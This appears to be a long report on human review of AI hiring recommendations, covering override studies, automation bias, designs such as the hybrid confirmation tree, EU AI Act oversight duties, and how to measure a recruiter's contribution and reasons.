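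Introducing the test was associated with about 25% longer job tenure, which mattered to these firms because half of new workers left within about 100 days. The researchers then counted how often each of 445 managers overrode the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, adjusting for the applicant pool and the number of openings. Managers who did this more often made worse hires on average. An increase of one standard deviation in the override rate was associated with 6% to 7% shorter tenure.

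The researchers found no sign that overrides brought in more productive workers, which might have made up for shorter stays, but they knew the hourly output of only about a quarter of hires. They also compared people hired out of order with better-scoring applicants whom the same managers passed over and hired later. Those passed over in favour of a red applicant stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red hires. The difference between yellow hires and the green applicants they displaced was only about 4% and could have been chance.

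The firms did not assign overrides at random. The data also did not include job offers, so some apparent overrides may have been second choices, hired after a green applicant turned the job down. The main result held when the researchers looked only at hiring rounds with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes that explanation less likely. The result is still an average, and a manager who overrules the test twice a year, for people she has good reason to believe in, may well do better than the test. The study also concerns an old questionnaire-based test and managers who would not supervise the workers they hired, so it is weaker evidence about skilled jobs where the interviewer will be the new hire's boss.

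#### How good each is alone

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment, bears on the comparison that Hoffman and colleagues could not make. The researchers advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and drew more than 3,000 applicants. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored about 1,000 recorded interviews. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found work a year later and how senior that work was. The share of women was also over ten percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores.

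The recruiters had ordinary weaknesses. Their scores changed with the time of day, their opinion of the first answer affected how they rated the rest, and they bunched their ratings together. No recruiter saw the AI's scores, so the experiment cannot show how recruiters would have responded to them. Employment is also an uncertain measure of success here, because most Fortune 100 companies use the same AI tool. If other employers used similar scores to hire these applicants, the scores would predict employment partly because they helped cause it.

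The best evidence comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together comes from fields other than hiring. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments that measured all three. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. An employer that compares its AI-informed recruiters only with unaided recruiters will therefore tend to see an improvement, even if the AI would have done better alone.

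The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, combining them usually helped. In one bird-identification task, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Dell'Acqua's result with the better AI fits this second pattern.

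The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all tested systems far weaker than those employers can buy now. If AI now outperforms people on more tasks, the second pattern should be more common, except where the reviewer knows something the AI does not. Laboratory tasks also have a known right answer and seldom affect anyone's career or lead to complaints, which limits how well the results apply to a hiring office.

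### Shaping the decision before anyone makes it

Experiments usually present the AI's advice as a separate item, such as a score beside a file. In actual hiring, the AI may also have written the job description, the interview questions and the summary of what the candidate said. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 people in the United States who recruit with generative AI. Most said that they made the decisions and the AI did only low-level work, but their descriptions of the work often suggested that the AI had a larger role.

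One director of recruitment said his organisation did not use AI for any real hiring decisions. It did use AI to transcribe conversations with hiring managers and turn them into interview questions and scoring criteria, which needed little further work. Another recruiter passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers, who could consult the transcripts but very rarely did. A third said she could "almost blindly" advance the candidates an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she was responsible for the agent and gave it instructions.

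Hiding the score from the recruiter until she has written her own view would not remove this kind of influence. If an AI system drafted criteria that gave five points for uninterrupted employment, a recruiter who applied them would still mark down an applicant with a two-year gap, even if she never saw a score. She would have reached her own judgement, but by a standard that nobody at the employer had really chosen.

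Some of these recruiters had not chosen to use AI either. They said their companies set targets for using it, and that they could not otherwise handle the number of AI-written applications. Several had come to distrust résumés that matched the job too well, and relied instead on gut feeling or a sense of who would fit the culture. Recruiters can therefore rely heavily on AI at one stage and guess at the next. Surati and colleagues found evidence that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills, which would make their review less useful over time.

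The sample is small and consists of people who use generative AI and agreed to talk about it. Interviews also can't measure how many decisions would have changed without the AI. But the interviews do show why a recruiter's sincere claim to have made a decision is weak evidence of how she made it.

Recruiters can also resist the AI. The opinion article in Communications of the ACM describes recruiters who used to search candidate databases with precise keyword combinations and could see how each change affected the results. AI-driven search is less predictable. A recruiter who needs someone living in New York City for tax reasons may be offered people in Hoboken, New Jersey, and get different results from the same search a few hours later. Some recruiters respond by running many varied searches to confuse the system, then saving all the results in a spreadsheet and sorting them by hand.

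These recruiters are clearly using their own judgement, but the article gives no evidence that they find better candidates, and the extra work uses up time the tool was supposed to save. Some also guess candidates' sex or race from where they live or studied, to build a diverse pool. These guesses can be wrong, and this kind of human discretion can introduce bias as well as correct it. The article doesn't give the number of recruiters studied, so it illustrates resistance but can't show how common it is.

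### Overrides by judges and child-welfare screeners

In two studies of public agencies, reviewers departed from algorithms' advice for reasons that hiring experiments rarely capture. The statistical tools in both studies are now old, but the people using them were professionals handling real cases.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac examined felony sentencing in Virginia after the state gave judges scores for the risk of reoffending. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. Yet the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

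Part of the reason was age. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The judges' overrides were mistakes if the measure is reoffending, but they may have been correct given what a young person deserves. Few people would want defendants sentenced by an algorithm alone, and the study had no such group, so it can show only the effect of giving scores to judges with discretion.

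The clearest evidence that reviewers can catch an algorithm's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect use a risk score to help decide which to investigate. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores in some cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done.

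Staff changed their decisions once they had the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval, which is the opposite of automation bias. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not take into account, so they had an independent reason to doubt a score that did not fit those allegations.

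Because the accidental fault resembled an experiment, the finding is more persuasive than an interview study would be, but it concerns only one agency. The correct score was also only a better estimate of risk, so the researchers could show that staff resisted the faulty scores, but not that staff knew which children were in danger. A malfunction may also be easier to notice than a flaw that affects every case in the same direction. An oddly low score for a family facing a grave allegation stands out more than a small penalty for every employment gap.

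### Why the results differ

#### What the reviewer knows

The Allegheny staff had heard the call, and a manager who has interviewed a candidate likewise knows things that a score based on a CV can't include. The recruiter with 40 files is in a weaker position because she reads the same applications that the AI scored. Extra information helps only if it is a good guide to the job and the reviewer gives it the right weight. The managers whom Hoffman and colleagues studied had interviews, but those who overrode most often still did worse on average.

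#### How good each is alone

Someone reviewing an accurate AI's advice has to be selective about overruling it. This is difficult in hiring because few recruiters know how accurate they or the AI are. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study knew their system's accuracy and had practised with it, but they still overruled it too often. An employer should not expect better from a recruiter who has been told neither her own accuracy nor the AI's.

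#### What counts as a good decision

The Virginia judges were pursuing a goal that the score did not account for. Likewise, a manager may choose a candidate with lower predicted performance because the team needs someone who can train others. Such an override can be right even if the prediction was accurate. The employer has to decide whether the manager is allowed to pursue that goal, because no measure of accuracy can settle that question.

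#### Workload

Tired or hurried people have more reason to accept a recommendation. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé, and Dell'Acqua's unaided recruiters took about 20 seconds per application. The recruiter in the hiring example has three minutes, but real files may be longer. Neither experiment gave some participants more time than others, so we can't tell from them how much extra time would have helped. More time alone is unlikely to stop people from deferring to the AI, because a recruiter can spend ten minutes on two equally good candidates and still choose the one the AI recommends.

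#### Who takes the blame for an override

Suppose the recruiter interviews someone the AI ranked low, and that person is hired and fails. Anyone can look up the score and ask why she ignored it. But if she follows the AI and rejects someone who would have been excellent, nobody will ever know. Agreeing with the AI is therefore safest for her, even when she has doubts. An employer can add to this pressure by requiring written justification only for overrides, or by investigating overrides, as in Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits.

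People can resist the incentive, as the Allegheny staff did when they sought a supervisor's approval to depart from a wrong score. They may have feared the consequences of missing a child in danger more than an awkward conversation. A recruiter who passes over a good applicant has no comparable fear. None of these studies varied who would be blamed, so the size of this effect in hiring is unknown. Whom the public would blame is a separate question.

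### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green draws a policy lesson from evidence like this. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, and others require meaningful human input.

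He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. If he is right, the policies fail and also legitimise tools that agencies should reject. When a rule allows an algorithm that is too biased or unreliable to run alone to operate under human oversight, the algorithm looks acceptable, although the overseer will correct few of its errors. The rule also moves blame from those who bought and built the tool to the official who approved its output.

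The same thing can happen at a company. A vendor can describe its scoring as decision support, and the employer can say that its recruiter makes every decision. If the scoring penalises employment gaps, each can point to the recruiter as the safeguard, even though she has three minutes per file and no way to see the pattern. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings article by the researchers behind the University of Washington experiment, reaches the related conclusion that policies calling for a human in the loop fall short because people can't adequately identify and correct an AI's bias.

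Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. This would shift the burden from the person at the end of the process to the institution that chooses the tool.

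Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, made a similar proposal for the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. He called for tests of human oversight and argued that nobody should rely on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. This would apply Green's requirement for the whole decision to use an algorithm to a single safeguard, human oversight.

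The Allegheny study is the best empirical answer to Green's pessimism because it shows that professionals with independent information can resist a faulty score. It is compatible with his proposal, since an agency with similar results could present them and keep its reviewers. The study is evidence against a general assumption that human oversight is useless, although Wilson's and Dell'Acqua's experiments are reason not to assume that it works.

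A more difficult objection is that if an employer has to prove that an AI-informed process works but can keep an entirely human one without proving anything, it may keep recruiters who are less accurate and more biased. Avery and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real possibility. A fair version of Green's test would compare the proposed process with the present one, including its effect on groups who already fare badly. An employer filling a single post could never collect enough decisions to learn much from this comparison. A vendor with hundreds of customers could, although it has a stake in the result.

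Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Wilson and colleagues concluded that human reviewers, as employers now use them, would not prevent bias, but they opposed removing them because people bring flexibility, accountability and moral capacity. Those who value role-reversibility for its own sake would also keep the recruiter, even if tests showed that she corrected nothing. Green's argument still counts against this view. If the reviewer is there to show respect or give reasons, the employer should say so, and should not also cite her as protection against a biased score.

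The law complicates an employer's response to a bad test result. Suppose the employer with 500 applications finds that its recruiter's review of the 40 files changes nothing or makes the choices worse. In the UK, it could drop the review and offer those applicants the safeguards too. Under the GDPR, admitting that the review doesn't help could make 20 more rejections unlawful, so the employer has a strong reason never to run the test.

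## Setting up the human's review and measuring its effect

An employer that keeps a recruiter in the process has to decide what she is there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, observe that policymakers who require a person rarely specify the person's role, and that without a specified role nobody can tell whether adding the person helped. Employers have the same problem. Once an employer has defined the recruiter's role, it can decide what to show her, when to show her the AI's output, how much time to give her and what to do when she disagrees with the AI.

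### What the reviewer is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person might play. The last column applies them to the hiring example.

| Role | Purpose | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a general rule to an unusual case, or counteract bias | The recruiter notices that the AI misread an employment gap |
| Resilience | Take over from a failing system, or stop it | She halts the scoring when it gives everyone from one university zero |
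| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | She tells a rejected applicant which requirement he did not meet |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | An applicant knows that someone considered his application |
| Accountability | Take the liability or the blame | The employer names her as the person who decided |
| Stand-in | Show that the organisation has done something, or represent other people and their values | The employer mentions her when anyone asks about bias |
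| Friction | Slow automated decisions down | No rejection goes out until she has approved it |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | The employer keeps a post that software could replace |
| Interface | Connect the system to the people who use it | She helps applicants who cannot use the online form |

One person can fill several roles, but the roles call for different kinds of review. The recruiter needs the full file, and preferably some information the AI lacked, to correct an error in one applicant's score. She needs figures for many applicants to correct bias, because a small penalty for employment gaps can't be seen in a single file. She must understand what the score measures to give reasons for a decision. Otherwise, Crootof and colleagues warn, her explanation is "little more than a post hoc rationalization". If the employer mainly wants to show respect, she may not need the score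 at all.

Some of these roles can also make the process slower or less accurate, and a regulator may accept that for the sake of other values. If an employer added the recruiter to slow decisions down, it should not reward her for speed.

Crootof and colleagues illustrate error correction with MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to identify benefit fraud. It accused people and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the reviewers' effect exactly. The reviewers probably helped, but a process in which 44% of reviewed accusations are wrong needs other safeguards too.

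### What the reviewer sees

A badly designed display can lead a competent person to make mistakes. In 2017 the US destroyer *John McCain* collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. As Crootof and colleagues recount, the ship's screens showed which station controlled the steering in such small type that neither of two helmsmen realised the wrong station had control. The Navy found the captain at fault, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

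A recruitment screen can mislead in subtler ways. If it lists the top 40 applicants in rank order with a green tick beside 20 of them, the AI's recommendation is the first thing the recruiter learns about each one. She may not learn that the system scored someone without his portfolio because it could not open the file. A better screen would show the applications in random order, explain what the score predicts and flag anything in the application that the AI did not use.

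Many tools also display reasons for a score, such as "five years' relevant experience". Bansal and colleagues tested such explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's help made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. An explanation is most useful when the recruiter can check it quickly, for example by opening the work history and seeing that two of the five years were in another field.

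Warnings also seem to do little. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača that found limited effects from the kind of warning Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires alongside risk scores. An employer probably can't expect much from an on-screen reminder to the recruiter that the AI can be wrong.

### When the reviewer sees the AI's output

Showing the recruiter the AI's recommendation first is quicker and lets her spend most of her time on borderline applicants, but she then starts from the AI's answer and needs a reason to depart from it. Alternatively, she can read the file, record "interview" or "reject" with a brief reason, and only then see the AI's recommendation and revise her decision if she wants. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), researchers have tried this order because people tend both to trust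 bad AI advice and to distrust good advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways to prompt reflection. Some participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they asked. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. The task concerned nutrition and had no real consequences. Busy recruiters might resent the extra step more, and could get around it by typing one-word notes to reach the score sooner.

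Recording a judgement first may also make people less willing to change it. That would be a disadvantage with an accurate AI, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment already overruled their better system too often. An employer has good reason to ask for the recruiter's judgement first if it worries that she will copy the AI's bias, but less reason if it mainly worries that she ignores good advice. The record is also useful as evidence, for example in rebutting Colorado's presumption of AI influence.

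Even a recruiter who cannot see the scores knows that all 40 applicants made the AI's list. The employer could hide which applicants made it by mixing in ten unlabelled files drawn at random from the other 460. At three minutes each, these would add half an hour to the review. The employer would also see whether the recruiter would have interviewed people the AI ranked low, though ten files from one round are far too few to judge the cut-off.

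### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues propose keeping the human and AI judgements separate throughout. Their procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, has three steps:

1. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Every outcome therefore has the support of at least one person, and the AI's answer is overturned only if both people reject it.

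Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. The tree's accuracy is then *pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where they disagree and the second person sides with whichever is right. The average number of people needed per case is 2 − [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

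With recruiters who are right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time, the tree would be right about 88% of the time. Over 40 files, it would make about five mistakes, compared with six for the AI alone and ten for one recruiter. About 13 files would go to a second recruiter, bringing the total to 53 readings. A majority vote among recruiters, with a third recruiter reading the file only if the first two disagreed, would be right 84% of the time and take 95 readings.

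Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets that contained human judgements, machine judgements and the right answers. They simulated the procedure by combining the recorded judgements, so nobody followed it in practice.

| Task | Cases | People | Gain over a three-person majority vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
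| Skin cancer, other images | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Predicting whether defendants would be rearrested | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the majority vote, and it beat majority votes of 15 people on all six datasets. But it was less accurate than the machine alone on all of them.

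The calculation for the recruiters was more favourable because it assumed their errors were independent. If so, two recruiters who are each right 75% of the time are right 90% of the time when they agree. That is better than the AI's 85%, so letting them overrule it together makes sense. In the real datasets, people tended to make the same mistakes, so a second person's agreement was weaker evidence. Recruiters who trained at the same company and apply the same criteria probably share mistakes too.

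The results therefore favour the tree over a panel of people, but not over full automation if accuracy is all that matters. The tree suits an employer that wants a person behind each decision for other reasons and wants to lose as little accuracy as possible.

Using it in hiring would take some adjustment, because the tree assesses each applicant separately and might select 17 or 24 people when the manager has 20 interview slots. The employer can influence the number by changing how readily the AI recommends someone. Rejecting an applicant would take two people if the AI recommended everyone, while approving one would take two people if it recommended nobody. An employer mainly worried about missing good applicants could therefore set the AI to recommend more people.

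The second recruiter also needs protection from influence. She should not know whether the first recruiter or the AI favoured the applicant. If she receives only disputed files, she will know that the two disagreed on each one. Mixing in a few files on which they agreed would hide which ones were disputed.

### How long the review takes

It takes someone three minutes to read a file, so the time each design takes depends on the number of readings. The figures for the tree assume the same accuracies as before and independent errors.

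| Review | Readings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One recruiter reads the 40 | 40 | 2 hours |
| One recruiter reads the 40 and ten files from below the cut-off | 50 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Confirmation tree for the 40 | About 53 | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
| One recruiter reads all 500 | 500 | 25 hours |
| Confirmation tree for all 500 | About 663 | About 33 hours |

A one-minute note on each of the 40 files would add 40 minutes. Within the shortlist, the more careful designs take less than an extra hour.

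Three minutes per file is an assumption that an employer can test. Recruiters could judge each file in a sample after three minutes, then read for as long as they liked and judge it again. If they changed their minds about a quarter of the files, three minutes would be too short. The employer should also let the time vary, because reviewing an applicant without a required licence may take 30 seconds and reviewing a borderline one may take ten minutes. A target for average speed would push recruiters to rush the files that need more time.

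### What happens when the reviewer disagrees

Since agreeing with the AI is usually safest for the recruiter, the employer should at least ask her for the same short note whether she agrees or disagrees. If a supervisor checks a sample of her decisions, it should include agreements as well as overrides. The confirmation tree makes disagreement routine, because a disagreement leads to a second reading instead of an investigation.

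An override quota would be a mistake. A recruiter required to reverse four recommendations in every round could pick them at random, and would have to reverse good ones whenever the AI made fewer than four mistakes.

The employer also needs a fair way to respond when an override goes wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper that classifies the ways human review can fail, finds that the causes are often outside the reviewer's control and warns against making them a scapegoat. If someone the recruiter added to the list turns out to be a poor hire, the employer should check what the screen showed the recruiter and how long she had to decide. It should also count the poor hires the AI recommended, because otherwise only her mistakes will be visible.

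### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act will make parts of this design compulsory for many hiring systems. Article 14 is mainly about how the vendor builds the system. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the vendor to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
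- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer that deploys the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk under the Act's definition, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

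Neither article sets a minimum reading time, requires a person to read every application, or requires evidence that the oversight improves decisions. Article 14 requires two people to verify some results separately, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The duty on automation bias is to enable reviewers to be aware of it, and the experiment on warnings suggests that awareness alone may change little. An employer could therefore comply with both articles and still have a recruiter who corrects almost nothing.

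Adding her would not take it outside the Act, however. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026), human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply to a decision with enough human involvement. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on how vendors and deployers should comply.

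These duties do not bind hiring systems yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a European Union regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include specified uses in employment. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk. A tool that scores applicants is clearly high-risk.

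Some coverage still gives the old date. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) reported on 28 August that the rules had started that month and that no AI system could make a final hiring decision without a qualified human. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such general ban, though Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts solely automated decisions.

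Even after December 2027, some employers may fall outside these duties. If a vendor first put a model of its system on the market before that date, the Act will apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies of the model sold later, so an employer could buy one in 2028 and still be exempt. Public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for their use. An employer that relies on the exemption should ask its vendor for a record of design changes, because a single significant change could end it.

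### Measuring what the reviewer changes

Suppose the recruiter records her own judgement on each of the 40 files before seeing the AI's. Her judgement differs from the AI's on 12 applicants. She then adopts the AI's answer for eight of the 12 and keeps her own for the other four. In those four cases, she rejects two of the 20 people the AI recommended and adds two it did not.

#### Overrides and changes of mind

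The override rate is the share of final decisions that differ from the AI's recommendation, here four in 40, or 10%. It is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure how carefully people review the recommendations, because careful reviewers may rarely override the AI and frequent overrides can come from bias as easily as from care.

The judgements she recorded before seeing the AI's output are a better measure of its influence. She changed eight of her 40 decisions after seeing the output, or two-thirds of those where her first judgement had differed from it. An employer looking only at the override rate would not know about these eight people, four of whom would have been interviewed if she had kept to her first judgement.

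Some of those changes might have happened anyway, because people notice new things when they look at a file again. To allow for this, the employer could have her reconsider a random sample of files without seeing the AI's recommendation. If she changed her mind about one file in 20 in that sample, she would probably have changed about two of the 40 without any advice.

#### Planted errors

Neither of those figures shows whether she can spot a mistake. To test this, the employer can add files with recommendations it knows are wrong, such as a "reject" for an applicant who meets every criterion. It should use invented or old applications so that no real applicant loses an interview, and tell recruiters in advance that it will run such tests. The errors need to be as subtle as those the AI is likely to make.

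The employer should also plant correct recommendations, because otherwise a recruiter who overruled everything would get a perfect score. Suppose that over ten rounds she corrects 40 of 50 planted errors and wrongly changes five of 50 correct recommendations, so *c* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1 in the notation used earlier. Her review then reduces errors if the AI is wrong more than *f*/(*c* + *f*) of the time, or about one time in nine. A single round is too small for this calculation, because if she corrected four of five planted errors, her true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

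#### Outcomes of overrides

Planted errors require a known right answer, which real applications seldom have. The employer can instead look at what happened to the applicants whose results the recruiter changed. But it normally learns only about the two she added, because the two she removed never reach an interview.

Two extra interviews would solve much of this problem. The manager could interview and rate all 22 people without knowing whom the AI had recommended or what the recruiter had decided. If the two people the recruiter added did better than the two she removed, her overrides would have improved the list. Four people are too few to show a pattern, but ten rounds would provide 20 additions to compare with 20 removals. Interview ratings predict job performance imperfectly, so the employer should also track how its hires perform.

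With recorded first judgements and outcomes for enough applicants, the employer can compare the recruiter alone, the AI alone and the two together.

### Measuring responsibility with entropy

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a single number for the person's share in the choices. It measures causal responsibility, meaning the person's own contribution to the result, and does not settle who is liable. If X is the person's choice and Y is the AI's output, then:

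Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's choice before anyone knows the AI's output, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio is 0 if the AI's output completely determines the choice and 1 if the choice is independent of it. The second version of the equation in the paper mistakenly subtracts H(X) instead of H(Y) from the joint entropy.

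In the hiring example, the recruiter sends forward 20 of 40 people, so each applicant has an even chance and H(X) is 1 bit. She reversed the AI's advice on two of the 20 people it recommended and two of the other 20. Someone who knows the AI's advice can therefore predict her choice correctly nine times in ten. The remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.47 bits, and its ratio to H(X) is 0.47.

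This does not mean that she made 47% of the decisions. The ratio rises quickly with the first few reversals and then levels off:

| Recommendations reversed in each group of 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 |

The last row describes a recruiter who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends. She scores 0 because the AI's output still determines all her decisions.

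A recruiter who reversed the recommendations for two randomly chosen people in each group would score 0.47, the same as one who had found four real mistakes. The ratio therefore reflects how far her choices depended on the AI's output, not how well she judged. It can also suggest dependence where there was none, because a skilled recruiter who never saw the output would still often agree with a good AI and so score below 1. If she recorded her judgements before seeing the output, the employer could calculate the ratio for them and use it as a baseline.

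In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer asked people to classify items with help from systems of varying quality. Their model predicted how much people would contribute if they made the best use of the system, and its predictions correlated strongly with both their actual contribution and their own sense of it. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a system that was much better at it. They relied on the system less than they should have and so took on more responsibility than was good for the result. A high ratio can therefore be a bad sign, and an employer that set its recruiters a target of 0.47 would be rewarding some of them for overruling a more accurate system.

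The ratio also depends on which applicants the employer counts. Across all 500, the AI recommended 20 people and the recruiter still reversed four recommendations, but the other 460 rejections all followed the AI. Counting all 500 applicants lowers the ratio from 0.47 to 0.23.

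## Recording and reconstructing the reasons

Four of the 40 applicants lost an interview because the recruiter changed her mind after seeing the AI's output. Suppose one of them, Ruth, writes to ask why. The advertisement asked for three years' experience supervising staff. Ruth led a team for two years in a paid job, then ran her uncle's shop unpaid for two years, supervising four people. The AI scored her 71 out of 100 and did not recommend her; the lowest score it recommended was 74. In her final note, the recruiter gave the reason as "less supervisory experience than others".

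### Three meanings of "the reason"

Ruth could be asking what produced the AI's output, what persuaded the recruiter, or what would justify the decision. A justification is a fact about the applicant that, under the employer's criteria, makes rejection the right result. Such a fact can exist even if nobody considered it.

| Meaning | Ruth's case | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What moved the AI's output | The two years without a paid job lowered her score | Reruns of the system with a changed application |
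| What moved the recruiter | Probably the missing recommendation | Her notes from before and after she saw it |
| What would justify the decision | A rule that only paid supervision counts towards the three years | The job criteria, and how the employer applied them to others |

The recruiter's note matches neither cause. It might still give a good justification, but only if the employer had a rule about paid work.

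For the 460 applicants below the cut-off, no reviewer had any reason for the decision, so the employer can only explain the score and defend using it.

The actual cause of the decision matters even if Ruth did not meet the criteria, partly because discrimination law often depends on it. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an employer accused of dismissing a woman because of her age later learned that she had copied confidential documents, which it would have dismissed her for anyway. The US Supreme Court held that the discovery could reduce her remedy but did not defeat her claim. The cause also matters to other people. If the gap lowered Ruth's score, it probably lowered the scores of some of the 460 too, and a justification specific to Ruth would not correct that fault.

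Recording what caused a decision is not enough either. An employer could explain exactly how a gap in an applicant's work history lowered their score and still have no good reason to care about such gaps.

### Why the recruiter's account may be wrong

The recruiter's own account of why she decided as she did may be unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the classic warning against relying on such accounts. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40% picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

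Another experiment in the article is closer to recruitment. Students read the file of a woman applying for a counselling job and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied details such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, to measure how each detail affected the ratings. The students' accounts of what had influenced them mostly did not match those measurements, except when they judged her intelligence. But their accounts resembled the guesses of people who had never read the file. The students seem to have reported what would plausibly influence someone.

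Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that some of these tests were unfair, because no individual could have noticed an effect that shows up only when researchers compare groups. That is a good objection to the broad claim that people have no access to their own reasoning. But it doesn't help an employer much, because an AI's recommendation often affects a recruiter in ways that only a comparison of groups would reveal.

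Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. Participants saw pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained the supposed choice without difficulty, sometimes citing a feature that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a later study, they secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey of moral opinions, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

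Choosing a face in the experiment has no consequences, and a recruiter who spent an hour interviewing someone would probably notice if her verdict were reversed. A recruiter who spends three minutes on one of 40 files is closer to the experiment's conditions. If a screen shows her "rejected: limited supervisory experience" a month later, she might sincerely defend a reason she didn't have when she made the decision.

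K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report what they are currently attending to much more reliably than they explain it afterwards. A note the recruiter writes while reading is therefore better evidence than an interview after a complaint, though it can't reveal an influence they did not notice.

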